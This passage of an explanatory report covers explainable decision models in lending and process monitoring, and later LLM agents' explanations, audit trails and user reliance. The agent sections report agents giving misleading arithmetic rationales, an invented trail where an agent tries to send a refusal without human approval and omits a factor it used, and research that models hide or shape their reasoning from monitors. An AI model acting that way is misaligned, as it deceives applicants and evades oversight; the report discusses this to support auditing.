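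Checking such estimates is difficult because an event log records only what the organisation did. If a clerk phoned a customer, nobody can look up what would have happened without the call. *ProCause* (2025) trains a model to generate the missing outcomes, so that researchers can compare a recommendation with the alternatives. The comparison depends on the quality of the generated outcomes, and De Moor and colleagues also rely on partly artificial data to test their method. To find out whether a recommendation works for its own customers, an organisation still has to try it on some of them and treat the others as usual, as UWV did.

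## Decision tables and other models people can read

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual methods explain a black-box model's decisions after it has made them. A lender can instead use a model that people can follow. The reason for a refusal is then the rule that the workflow applied, so nobody has to reconstruct it.

### The loan case as a table

A decision table lists combinations of conditions and the result of each. The main standard for writing such tables is Decision Model and Notation (DMN), which an industry consortium called the Object Management Group publishes. The lender in case 1 could write its rule like this:

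| Rule | Debt ratio | Months in job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 40% | Under 12 | Refuse |
| 2 | Above 40% | 12 or more | Approve |
| 3 | 40% or less | – | Approve |

The dash means the input doesn't matter. A DMN table also has a hit policy, which determines what happens when a case fits several rows. Here the policy would be "unique", so no more than one row may fit any case. The applicant in case 1 has a debt ratio of 44% and seven months in the job, so rule 1 applies. Its two conditions are the reason for the refusal, and rules 2 and 3 show what would have led to an approval.

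The table makes the same decisions as the black box with its 0.45 cut-off:

| Facts that hold | Estimated risk | Black box | Decision table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | Approve | Approve |
| A | 0.30 | Approve | Approve |
| B | 0.20 | Approve | Approve |
| C | 0.20 | Approve | Approve |
| A and B | 0.50 | Refuse | Refuse |
| A and C | 0.40 | Approve | Approve |
| B and C | 0.30 | Approve | Approve |
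| A, B and C | 0.70 | Refuse | Refuse |

The table and the vendor's model agree on all eight combinations, although the table doesn't use C, the second request for documents. The lender could therefore replace the model with the table without changing anyone's result. If it kept the model and only showed applicants the table, the table would be a post-hoc explanation, and the lender would have to check it again whenever the vendor updated the model.

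The lender would lose the graded risk estimates. Applicants with estimated risks of 0.50 and 0.70 look the same in the table, so the lender couldn't charge them different interest rates or send only the borderline ones to Ana. It also couldn't move the cut-off freely, because this table only matches cut-offs from 0.40 to just under 0.50. Cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.60 would each need a different table, and both tables would include C because the second request can change the result at those cut-offs.

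DMN keeps the rule in a table outside the workflow, and a step in the workflow calls that table. *Extracting Process-Aware Decision Models from Object-Centric Process Data* (2024) calls this separation of concerns. The lender can change the 40% limit without redesigning the process, and an auditor can find the whole rule in one place.

### Rules mined from an event log

Many organisations have never written their rules down as a table. Decision mining tries to recover them from the event log in four steps:

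1. Build a map of the process from the log.
2. Find the decision points, where a case can take more than one path.
3. Replay past cases on the map, and record what the organisation knew at each decision point and which path the case took.
4. Fit a decision tree for each point and read off the conditions that lead to each path.

In the sample log, cases diverge after "Documents received" and after "Risk scored". Two cases are too few to learn from, but with thousands, the tree for the later point might recover the rule about debt ratio and months in the job. If the log also stored the estimated risk, the tree would probably use "risk above 0.45" instead, which predicts every refusal but is useless to an applicant. The tree for the earlier point might show that second requests come mostly from one team, which a manager would want to know.

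A mined rule describes what an organisation did, including any breaches of its own policy, so it can't justify a decision until someone checks it against that policy.

*Decision-Aware Suffix Prediction and Reasoning of Business Processes* (Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma, 2026) uses mined rules to justify forecasts of the remaining steps in a case. In one invented purchasing case, reviewers had rejected a request twice, and the software predicted an approval. The reasons it gave were that the request came from the finance department, the budget had been approved and the amount was 6,046.76. However, the amount and the budget status were themselves predictions by the software.

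The rules given as reasons came from a small decision tree, while a more accurate gradient boosting model guided the forecasts at decision points. On a log of sepsis patients, all the conditions of the relevant rule held for 71% to 93% of the forecasts that the software tried to explain, depending on the forecasting model. On a log of travel expense claims, they held for only 17% to 37%. For organisations that care most about interpretability, Mustroph and Rinderle-Ma recommend using the tree both to guide the forecasts and to explain them.

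### Scorecards

Scorecards are the points systems that the CFPB's two methods for choosing reasons assume. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* lists health records among their other uses. Suppose the lender gives 3 points for a high debt ratio, 2 for a short time in the job and 1 for a second request, then converts the total to a risk:

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
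| Estimated risk | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The points system reproduces the black box exactly, including the graded risk. Case 1 has 6 points, and the lender refuses at 5 or more. Anyone can check the sum and see that the debt ratio contributed most. But the lender has to count its own second request to get the graded risk, and might then have to name that request in the adverse action notice. A points system fits the three facts perfectly here, which would be unusual for a larger model.

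Lenders usually derive the points from a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability. Adding one unit to an input multiplies the odds of default by e^β, where β is the input's weight, so a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that this method had become the industry default by the 1990s and that nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending.

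### Additive models

Logistic regression assumes that each extra percentage point of debt has the same effect on the log of the odds, whether the ratio rises from 10% to 11% or from 60% to 61%. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

g(risk) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here g converts the risk to a scale on which effects add up, and each f is a curve for one input. The explainable boosting machine, a popular version, learns the curves by fitting small trees to one input at a time, cycling through the inputs up to ten thousand times. A bank can plot the curve for the debt ratio and see where the risk starts to climb. It can explain a refusal by reading the applicant's contributions from the curves and ranking them.

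Curves for single inputs can't represent combinations of inputs. In the loan model, the separate effects of the three facts add up to a risk of 0.50 for case 1. Without the second request, the total is 0.40 and the loan would be approved, so the second request would decide the outcome. Adding a term worth 0.10 for applicants with both A and B raises the two risks to 0.60 and 0.50, and all eight decisions match the black box again.

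Models with such pair terms are harder to read, since 30 inputs have 435 possible pairs. The lender also has to decide how to count a pair's effect when ranking the reasons for a decision. *findr* (2026), which proposes a credit risk model, notes that additive models stay transparent only if developers restrict how effects and interactions enter them.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. The argument has five premises:

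1. When the data have meaningful columns, such as income and age, a readable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.
2. A separate explanation can't match a black box completely, so it is wrong for some cases.
3. People often need to combine a model's output with facts it doesn't use, which they can't do properly if they don't know what it already counts.
4. Complicated models invite mistakes. With 130 inputs and a 1% chance of a typing error in each, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.
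5. Companies profit from selling secret models but don't bear the cost when a prediction is wrong.

Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

The first premise matters most, because the others show only that black boxes have drawbacks. Rudin supports it with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. This is a weak test of black boxes in general, since experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is opaque only because it is secret. A 2018 contest run by the credit scoring company FICO is more relevant. Entrants had to build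 a black box to predict default and then explain it, but a readable additive model was just as accurate and won one of the prizes.

Rudin also offers a hypothesis about why this might happen often. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and the larger that set of models is, the more likely it is to include a readable one. Finding the readable model can take more expertise and computing. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

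### How much accuracy readable models lose

The evidence that black boxes outperform readable models is mixed for process prediction, although Mehdiyev and colleagues write that black boxes often do better. In *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*, Stevens and De Smedt (2022) tested seven models on 13 event logs. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. On their scale, 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The averages below leave out one sepsis log on which no model scored above 57.

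| Model | Readable form? | Average AUC, 12 logs | AUC, factory log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 89.8 | 59.0 |
| Decision tree with a logistic regression in each branch | Yes | 89.2 | 61.3 |
| Weighted rules | Yes | 84.7 | 59.0 |
| Random forest | No | 89.9 | 71.4 |
| Gradient boosting | No | 89.8 | 75.9 |
| Recurrent neural network | No | 83.5 | 60.6 |
| Convolutional neural network | No | 83.7 | 69.5 |

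On average, logistic regression matched the best black-box models, but on the factory log it trailed gradient boosting by 17 points. That log has only 220 cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The study doesn't cover lending. Its 13 logs come from only four sources: a gynaecology department, Dutch building permit offices, sepsis patients and a factory.

A model in a readable form can still be hard to read. For one office's building permits, the tree with regressions used about 224 of the 389 available inputs and scored 93.7. Ordinary logistic regression used 15 and scored 93.4, while the weighted rules used six and scored 89.2. Few people could follow 224 weights, and here the extra ones added almost no accuracy over logistic regression.

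The usual reference in credit scoring is a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, it found consistent gains of 3 to 5 AUC points for ensembles, which combine many models. If a lender paired borrowers who default with borrowers who repay, a gain of 4 points would mean ranking four more pairs correctly in every hundred.

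Additive models seem to narrow the gap between readable models and black boxes. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) used SHAP to pick ten inputs from a black box trained on loans from the US platform Lending Club. Readable models using only those ten inputs, an 88.5% reduction, performed about as well as the black box. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which is not limited to credit, a black box scored 91.7 and an additive model 90.0. The paper treats this as a real loss in performance and favours an accurate black box with explanations added.

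Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested their own additive model with pair terms on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. On 40 datasets, they also removed a region of the training data and tested the models on cases from that region. The additive model lost less accuracy there than LightGBM, a leading gradient boosting method. This could matter to a lender that starts to attract a new kind of customer, although the models in these tests predicted numbers rather than categories such as default.

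Additive models do worst when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Simplifying a model further can lower its performance much more. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) began with an equation that multiplied 42 inputs to predict loan default. It scored 0.886 on a measure suited to rare outcomes, where random guessing would score about 0.10. Cutting the inputs to about seven barely changed the score, to 0.885, but turning each input into a yes-or-no condition and adding up points reduced it to 0.329.

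That drop exaggerates how much performance scorecards lose, because the team split every input at its median instead of looking for the best cutoffs. The inputs also included interest received and the latest payment, which a lender learns only after making the loan, so these scores don't measure how well the models would judge applications. On a dataset of credit card customers, the drop was much smaller, from 0.380 to 0.303.

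An accuracy gap of even 2 points can hurt applicants as well as lenders because, to keep its losses the same, a lender using the less accurate model has to refuse more people who would have repaid. Rudin's rule doesn't cover such cases because it applies only when the readable model is equally accurate. Supervisors may accept some loss of explainability, but a US lender still has to state its actual reasons for a refusal, so a readable model is probably worth a 2-point loss of accuracy for many lenders.

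### Large tables and inputs that are scores

Decision tables grow quickly because even ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations. Dashes merge many rows, but a realistic credit policy could still fill pages. Rudin proposes writing the policy as a list of rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal, and showing the applicant only the rule that applied. Each explanation then stays short, even if the list has hundreds of rules.

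Citing one rule as the reason for a refusal is enough when the applicant broke only one. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone who has spent less than a year both in their job and at their address. The applicant in case 1 moved recently and breaks both this rule and the one about debt. If the lender cited only the debt rule, the applicant could pay off the debt and be refused again, so the lender should list every rule that applied. An auditor would still have to read all the lender's rules.

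A readable table can also depend on inputs from a model that nobody can read. "Refuse if the estimated risk is above 0.45" is a decision table with one rule, and the lender in case 1 already uses it. An insurer's rule that ended cover after the predicted length of stay would also be easy to read but hard to dispute. DMN includes a diagram of which decisions and data feed into each decision, so a lender can at least mark where the readable part ends.

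## Reasons written by language models and AI agents

A clerk can read the reason for a refusal from a decision table, but someone still has to write the letter to the applicant. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can write that letter in seconds. It can also answer questions about how a process runs, or act as an agent that decides the case and writes the reasons. The risk to faithfulness differs in each use.

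| Use | What the model works from | How a false reason can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Wording another method's result | SHAP shares or a counterfactual | The text distorts or drops part of a correct result |
| Explaining a process | The event log and a map of the process | The model fills a gap in the log with a plausible guess |
| Deciding a case and giving reasons | The whole file, plus whatever its tools return | The stated reason isn't what drove the decision |

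### Wording another method's result

Suppose the lender gives a language model the SHAP shares for case 1 and asks for a paragraph that the applicant can understand. The sentence "Your debt ratio raised your estimated risk the most" would match the shares. The sentence "After a year in your job, your estimated risk would have been 18 percentage points lower" would be false. The share for time in the job is 18 points, but the risk would have fallen by 30. The model might also describe the lender's second request as "problems with your documents", which would blame the applicant for something the lender did.

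The lender can catch such errors because it has a correct result to compare the text with. Software could check that every number in the paragraph matches one of the shares, but it would miss the false sentence about the job. It would be safer for a person to approve one fixed sentence for each factor. With three factors, the lender would need only three sentences, and the language model would add little to the letter. The model would be more useful for answering applicants' follow-up questions, which nobody can write out in advance.

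Good wording cannot make a paragraph more faithful than the method used to identify the reasons. If the lender's choice of reference group hid the second request, the paragraph would omit it too.

Kubrak and colleagues (2025), in *Explanatory Capabilities of Large Language Models in Prescriptive Process Monitoring*, tested this kind of use on recommendations for running cases. They connected a language model to an existing recommendation system and wrote prompts based on the questions users typically ask. The model's explanations were detailed enough and helped users understand the recommendations. But they didn't adequately explain why the system recommended an action, and they didn't always help users judge whether to trust it.

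Better wording may not fix an explanation when the system has no record of the underlying reason. For example, a system that recommends phoning a customer may hold only a forecast of the result with and without the call. If nobody has recorded why calls work, a language model can either leave the question open or make up an answer.

### Explaining a process from its log

The most developed attempt to have a language model explain a whole process is SAX4BPM, an open-source library. SAX stands for "situation-aware explainability". Its developers, at IBM Research and Eindhoven University of Technology, describe it in a paper by Fahland, Fournier and colleagues (2024), *How well can a large language model explain business processes*. The library derives three inputs from an event log:

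- **A process map**, which records which activities follow which, and how often.
- **A causal graph**, which estimates from the timing of activities whether one depends on another.
- **Feature importance**, which comes from training a separate model to predict an outcome and applying a method such as SHAP or LIME to it.

The software puts these inputs into a prompt together with the user's question, and the language model writes an answer.

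In the paper's example, a city wants to know why fines for cars parked in hazardous places take so long. The process map shows officials submitting a long form and then calling a tow truck, but the causal graph shows no dependence between the two steps. A model given only the map might wrongly report that the form delays the truck. The feature importances point to the section of the form on hazardous circumstances (0.9) and the choice of towing company (0.6).

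*Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* (2025), which builds on the SAX4BPM library, presents language models as a way to avoid training models specifically for explanation. That is only partly true of SAX4BPM, which still trains a predictive model to get the feature importances. The language model writes up the results in place of an analyst.

None of the three inputs could explain why Ben asked for documents again, which is the hardest question about case 1. The process map would show only that a second request sometimes follows the arrival of documents. A language model asked for Ben's reason might answer that the first documents were incomplete, because that is the usual reason in loan offices. That answer could be right, but nothing in the log supports it. A misleading answer like this is harder to catch than a wrongly worded SHAP share, since the lender has no correct answer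 to compare it with.

Fahland and colleagues tested whether giving OpenAI's GPT-4 richer inputs made its explanations seem better. They recruited students, IBM employees and Reddit users and analysed 47 responses. Each participant read about late pizza deliveries, slow parking fines and slow loan offers, the last taken from a public loan log. For each case they saw a correct explanation by the researchers and one by GPT-4, then rated GPT-4's from 1 to 7. Half the ratings concerned fidelity (whether the explanation seemed complete, truthful and clear about causes) and half concerned interpretability (whether it was clear, compact and easy to follow). Two groups rated explanations that GPT-4 wrote from different inputs.

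| Case | Input added | Fidelity without it | Fidelity with it | Interpretability without it | Interpretability with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | Process map | 3.86 | 4.44 | 4.16 | 3.98 |
| Parking fines | Causal graph | 3.23 | 3.71 | 3.63 | 2.56 |
| Loan offers | Causal graph | 3.62 | 4.05 | 3.25 | 3.31 |

The evidence is weak for the paper's conclusion that extra knowledge improved perceived fidelity at some cost to interpretability. Before adjustment, none of the three differences in fidelity was statistically significant, and interpretability differed significantly only for parking fines. The results became significant once the team adjusted for how much participants trusted the tool and how curious they were. But the reported test covers trust, curiosity and the extra knowledge together, and trust alone strongly affected the ratings in all three cases. After the adjustment,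 the gaps in fidelity were almost two standard errors for pizza and loans and about one for parking fines.

The paper also contains mistakes. One passage assigns the causal graph to the other parking group, which would reverse that row of the table. The published averages for truthfulness and causes are identical in the pizza and loan cases, probably because of a copying error.

The study measured how faithful the explanations seemed when shown next to a correct answer. The researchers had also checked GPT-4's text before showing it to anyone. The study therefore can't show how often the model made things up, or whether a reader without the correct answer would have noticed.

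Van Oerle, Bemthuis and Bukhsh (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Process Explanations under Progressive Behavioral-Input Reduction*, tested how the amount of event data affects a language model's explanations of a process. They took five artificial logs of a factory workshop, each with about 240,000 to 350,000 events, and built process maps from the first 5 events, the first 10, and so on up to the full log. Meta's Llama 3.3 then described each map, named bottlenecks and suggested improvements. A separate copy of the model scored each text out of 10, using the map of the full log as its reference. The average score rose from about 4.7 with 5 events to 6.9 with 1,000 and about 8 with the full log.

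These scores are hard to trust as a measure of accuracy, and the team treats them only as comparisons. In its scoring guide, a score of 4 to 6 means the text mentions all the main elements. The average case has about 240 events, so a score of 4.7 for a description of five events looks too high. The maps were Petri nets, which normally show the possible order of steps but not how long cases wait, so Llama could only guess at bottlenecks from features such as loops. The judge worked from the same kind of map and couldn't check those guesses against real waiting times.

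Van Oerle and colleagues also describe a study by Lashkevich and colleagues in which a language model analysed the causes of waiting times and suggested changes. Users found the suggestions more relevant and practical when the prompt included a catalogue of known ways to redesign a process. This fits the reasoning behind SAX4BPM that a model does better when given the relevant facts than when relying on general knowledge.

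### An agent that scores vendors

When an agent makes a decision, it is explaining its own work rather than someone else's. UK financial firms are moving from experimenting with agents to deploying them, according to the country's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that not only give information but also move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

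Fettke and colleagues show what an agent's explanation could look like through an agent that evaluates companies applying to become suppliers. A fictional vendor offers logistics software for $1.4 million, with delivery in 14 months. The agent is instructed to score four criteria from 0 to 10, weight the scores and justify each one. It sends any vendor with a total below 5.0 for further review. The last column of the table shows, for each criterion, what the vendor's total would be if only that score were raised to 10.

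| Criterion | Weight | Agent's score | Weighted points | Total with a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 30% | 5 | 1.50 | 5.55 |
| Delivery time | 25% | 4 | 1.00 | 5.55 |
| Compliance | 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 5.80 |
| Reputation | 20% | 4 | 0.80 | 5.25 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **4.05** | |

The agent correctly gave the total as 4.05 and flagged the vendor, but wrote in its explanation, "Adding compliance would improve score to 6.3." Under its scoring rule, even a perfect compliance score would raise the total to only 5.80.

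The 6.30 seems to come from adding 2.25 to 4.05, since another part of the explanation lists a contribution of −2.25 for compliance. But that contribution is impossible too. When a score is a weighted sum, an input's SHAP contribution is its weight multiplied by the gap between its value and the reference value. With a weight of 25%, a contribution of −2.25 would require the reference vendor to score 9 points higher on compliance, which is 12 out of 10.

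The explanation also attributes 87% of the "score gap" to compliance and delivery time. But these two criteria account for 55% of the gap between this vendor and a perfect one, and 79% of the gap between this vendor and one that just reaches the threshold by scoring 5 on everything.

A vendor that relied on this explanation would get some useful advice, since compliance is the criterion with the most room for improvement. But the agent also lists a shorter delivery time as a required improvement, although raising the compliance score from 3 to 7 would be enough to reach 5.05. The agent justifies the low compliance score partly with "No ISO cert" and "No GDPR", when the application simply did not mention either. A vendor that already holds the certificate might only need to send a copy.

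Fettke and colleagues use the example to illustrate how to design explanations into an agent, and they expect a sturdier system to do the scoring with a dedicated tool instead of the model. The example is a single invented case, so it isn't evidence of how often agents make such errors, but it does show how convincing the errors can look. Because the explanation has labelled fields, exact decimals and a list of techniques used ("causal-inference" and "SHAP-style"), few vendors would think to redo the sums.

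A short program could prevent the arithmetic errors by recalculating the total whenever the agent proposes a change. The scores themselves are a harder problem, because the agent lists facts about the vendor's compliance but no rule connects those facts to a 3 instead of a 2 or a 4. An auditor can check whether the facts are true and whether 25% of 3 is 0.75, but the choice of a 3 depends on the model's judgement.

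### Whether stated reasoning matches the decision

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text may not show how the model decided, even though it appears to, because the model can write it without using it to reach the answer.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested agents in a poker simulator that has a known reference action for every decision. The tests measured whether an agent's stated conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether the agent then acted on that conclusion. The agents almost always acted on their conclusions, with mismatch rates of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable, and no single kind of failure accounted for most of the problems.

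The low mismatch rates came from agents that stated their conclusions in a marked field. When Wang's software extracted conclusions from ordinary prose instead, it measured mismatch rates of 22% to 26%, mostly because of extraction errors. A lender that uses an agent should therefore require it to record its decision in a fixed field, separate from the explanation.

A faithful explanation must be consistent, but a consistent explanation isn't always faithful. An agent could write sound reasoning about an applicant's debts, conclude that the lender should refuse, and then refuse, even though the refusal depended on the applicant's surname. This case would pass all of Wang's checks. To detect the surname's influence, the lender would have to change the surname and run the case again.

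Evidence from the most advanced models suggests that lenders should not expect this to get easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests such models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another language model that reads the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. They found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

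AISI tests for dangerous behaviour, so its results are only indirect evidence about how models explain loan refusals. But a model that can solve a hard problem without writing out its steps can presumably decide a loan application that way too. Any reasons it gave would then be written separately, and might not come from the computation that produced the decision. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that better capabilities should not come at the expense of scrutiny.

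### What an audit trail records

A rationale is the agent's account of its reasons. An audit trail is a record that the surrounding software makes of events as they happen. The trail should include the information the agent received, the versions of the model and its instructions, each use of a tool, and each approval by a person.

*CXBench* (2026), a test of agents that handle customer service in regulated businesses, uses a record of this kind. The software adds every message, tool call, result, confirmation and submission to the end of a list and never edits earlier entries. The entries are numbered, so a checker can verify that the agent gave a required disclosure before it submitted a request. The record also separates the agent's actions from those of the customer and the surrounding software, and it includes the agent's blocked attempts. An agent that reached the right result but tried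 to bypass a confirmation would therefore fail the process check.

Suppose the lender replaces the fixed cut-off in case 1 with an agent that weighs the risk score against the rest of the file. An invented audit trail might look like this:

| No. | Source | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workflow | Assigned case | Agent version 5, instructions version 12 |
| 2 | Agent | Opened credit policy | Policy version 8 |
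| 3 | Agent | Called risk model | Model version 3, all inputs, result 0.70 |
| 4 | Agent | Searched for news about the employer | Article about planned job cuts |
| 5 | Agent | Wrote rationale | "High debt ratio and short time in job" |
| 6 | Agent | Tried to send refusal | Blocked, no approval |
| 7 | Ana | Approved refusal | Nine seconds after opening the file |
| 8 | Workflow | Sent refusal | Copy of the notice |

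The rationale gives a valid ground under the lender's policy, and an auditor who saw only the rationale would probably find nothing wrong. The trail shows that the agent had read an article about job cuts at the applicant's employer, that it tried to send the refusal without approval, and that Ana approved it almost at once. The article also matters for the adverse action notice, because a US lender has to name the principal factors it actually considered.

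The trail doesn't show whether the article changed the decision. The auditor can test this by running the case many times with the article and many times without it, since an agent's answers can vary from run to run. If the agent refused the loan 95 times in 100 with the article and 60 times in 100 without it, the article raised the chance of refusal by about 35 percentage points. The test requires the same versions of the agent and its instructions, and a vendor may have withdrawn the old model by the time of the audit.

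| What the auditor wants to know | From the rationale | From the audit trail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stated reason justify the refusal? | Yes, after comparing it with the policy | Which version of the policy applied |
| What information did the agent have? | Only what the text mentions | Every document and search result |
| Did the agent open the policy before deciding? | At most, a claim that it did | Yes, from the order of events |
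| Who approved the refusal, and how quickly? | Nothing | The name and the time |
| Did the article affect the decision? | No reliable answer | No direct answer, but enough detail to rerun the case |

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates two uses of agent logs. Process quality evaluation measures how well an agent worked, for instance whether it made steady progress. Execution verification checks whether the agent met a specific requirement or whether the log supports a specific claim. An auditor who examines a refusal mostly needs execution verification, because an agent could score well on process quality even if it skipped a mandatory check.

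A good trail also doesn't settle what an agent should be allowed to do. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (2026) argues that researchers have not yet defined what evidence from event logs should authorise an agent to act. For example, if an agent stopped making second requests for documents just to reduce refusals, that would be a bad decision even if the trail recorded it accurately.

### Logging duties

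Regulation B requires US lenders to keep their records of a consumer application for 25 months, including the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons. If a computerised system decides only on the items someone enters into it, the official commentary lets the lender keep just those items. That suits a scorecard with a dozen inputs, but an agent that reads the whole file and searches the news uses much more. The lender would be wise to keep everything the agent retrieved, including the article about job cuts.

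Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include credit-scoring systems, to record events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and banks must keep them as part of the records that financial law requires. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027. A dispute can last much longer than six months, as CK's case in Austria showed.

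To protect electronic patient information, the security rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires American hospitals and insurers to record and examine activity in the systems that hold it. The resulting log could show that an insurer's AI agent opened a patient's scan at a certain time, but it need not show which criterion the agent applied or why it recommended a refusal.

None of these three duties specifically requires an organisation to keep an agent's instructions, model version or tool calls, although a supervisor could read the lending and AI Act rules as covering them. The US guidance on model risk doesn't fill this gap, because it excludes agentic AI. For now, organisations largely decide for themselves how much of an agent's work an auditor can reconstruct.

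## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Researchers test whether explanations help by giving them to people and recording what those people understand, how much they trust the software and what they decide. After seeing an explanation, someone may trust the software more but make worse decisions.

### Understanding, trust and reliance

Understanding means being able to say correctly what a model does. Researchers measure it by asking people questions such as "Which input counted most?" or having them predict the model's output for a new case. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring: A User Evaluation* (Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2011 experiment of this kind, in which 51 non-experts did significantly better with decision tables than with decision trees or rules.

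Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments on decisions with AI advice. Some measure how often people agree with the advice or change their first decision after seeing it, but neither measure shows whether the advice was right. Measuring appropriate reliance means counting responses to right and wrong advice separately. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject right advice.

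Suppose software recommends approving or refusing 100 treatment requests, and a panel of doctors later finds that 80 of the recommendations were right under the insurer's criteria. The table shows how a reviewer at the insurer might decide the same requests when given no reasons, well-written but empty reasons, or reasons that cite the relevant page of the patient's record. The last row shows a reviewer who accepts every recommendation.

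| Reasons shown | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | Agreement with the software | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 | 68% | 72 |
| Well-written but empty | 68 | 2 | 86% | 70 |
| Easy to check | 72 | 12 | 80% | 84 |
| Any (accepts everything) | 80 | 0 | 100% | 80 |

With the empty reasons, the reviewer's agreement rises from 68% to 86%, and a questionnaire would probably show more trust as well, but the reviewer makes two more mistakes than with no reasons. Accuracy alone can also mislead, because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation makes 80 right decisions, more than the reviewer managed without reasons, but catches none of the wrong recommendations.

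These counts don't show what the reviewer would have decided alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore decided first, saw the advice and could then change their minds. Suppose the reviewer's first decision was wrong on 28 of the 80 requests where the advice was right, and correct on 15 of the 20 where the advice was wrong. Without reasons, she corrects 8 of the 28 mistakes and gives up 3 of the 15 correct decisions. With the empty reasons, she corrects 16 mistakes but gives up 13 correct decisions. Her relative AI reliance, the share of her mistakes that she corrects after right advice, is then 57%, and her relative self-reliance, the share of her correct decisions that she keeps despite wrong advice, is 13%.

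The experiments tried many ways to improve reliance. Raees and Papangelis count seven with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Making people think harder or offering a second opinion tended to help. Explanations that listed the influential inputs, as SHAP and LIME do, had no effect on appropriate reliance in the experiments Raees and Papangelis cite.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on advice that draws on several kinds of data. Explanations in ordinary language slightly raised appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one overall recommendation and by 3.8 points when they saw separate advice for each kind of data. The explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice. But their effect on following the advice was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so the experiment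 doesn't show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

How much an experiment can prove depends on its design.

| What participants do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Think aloud while using an explanation | How people misread it | How common the mistake is, or whether people would do better without the explanation |
| Answer questions about what is on the screen | Whether they can find and read the information | Whether their decisions improve |
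| Decide with advice that is always right | Whether explanations make people accept good advice | Whether they would also accept bad advice |
| Decide with right and wrong advice, with or without an explanation at random | Whether explanations improve appropriate reliance | Whether the effect lasts in daily work |
| Decide with deliberately wrong explanations | Whether people check the reasons at all | Whether genuine explanations help |

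### Tests with process analysts

Few researchers in process prediction have run any of these tests. Of the 107 studies that Mehdiyev and colleagues reviewed, 18 formally evaluated their explanations. Fewer must have tested them on people, because several of the 18 only calculated measures such as stability or the number of rules. The review describes eight evaluations individually, and only one involved users. One reason is that most researchers work with public event logs and have no access to the staff who handled the cases.

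Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues interviewed eight specialists in business process management, four of whom also knew machine learning. The interviews took 68 to 109 minutes each, and participants thought aloud as they worked through two scenarios. In the medical one, software predicted whether a patient with a fracture would recover quickly. In the other, it predicted whether a bank would carry out a request to close an account or send the request to credit collection.

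Participants used three charts. One showed the SHAP values for a single case, and another showed how those values changed as the case went on. The third covered the whole log and showed how often cases had ended well for each value of one input.

Nearly all participants struggled at first. The order of the inputs on the SHAP chart had no meaning, but two participants read it as a ranking by importance and one as the order of events. Some needed the interviewer to explain what "correlation" meant on the chart. Participants still rated this chart the easiest of the three, and the chart of changing values the hardest.

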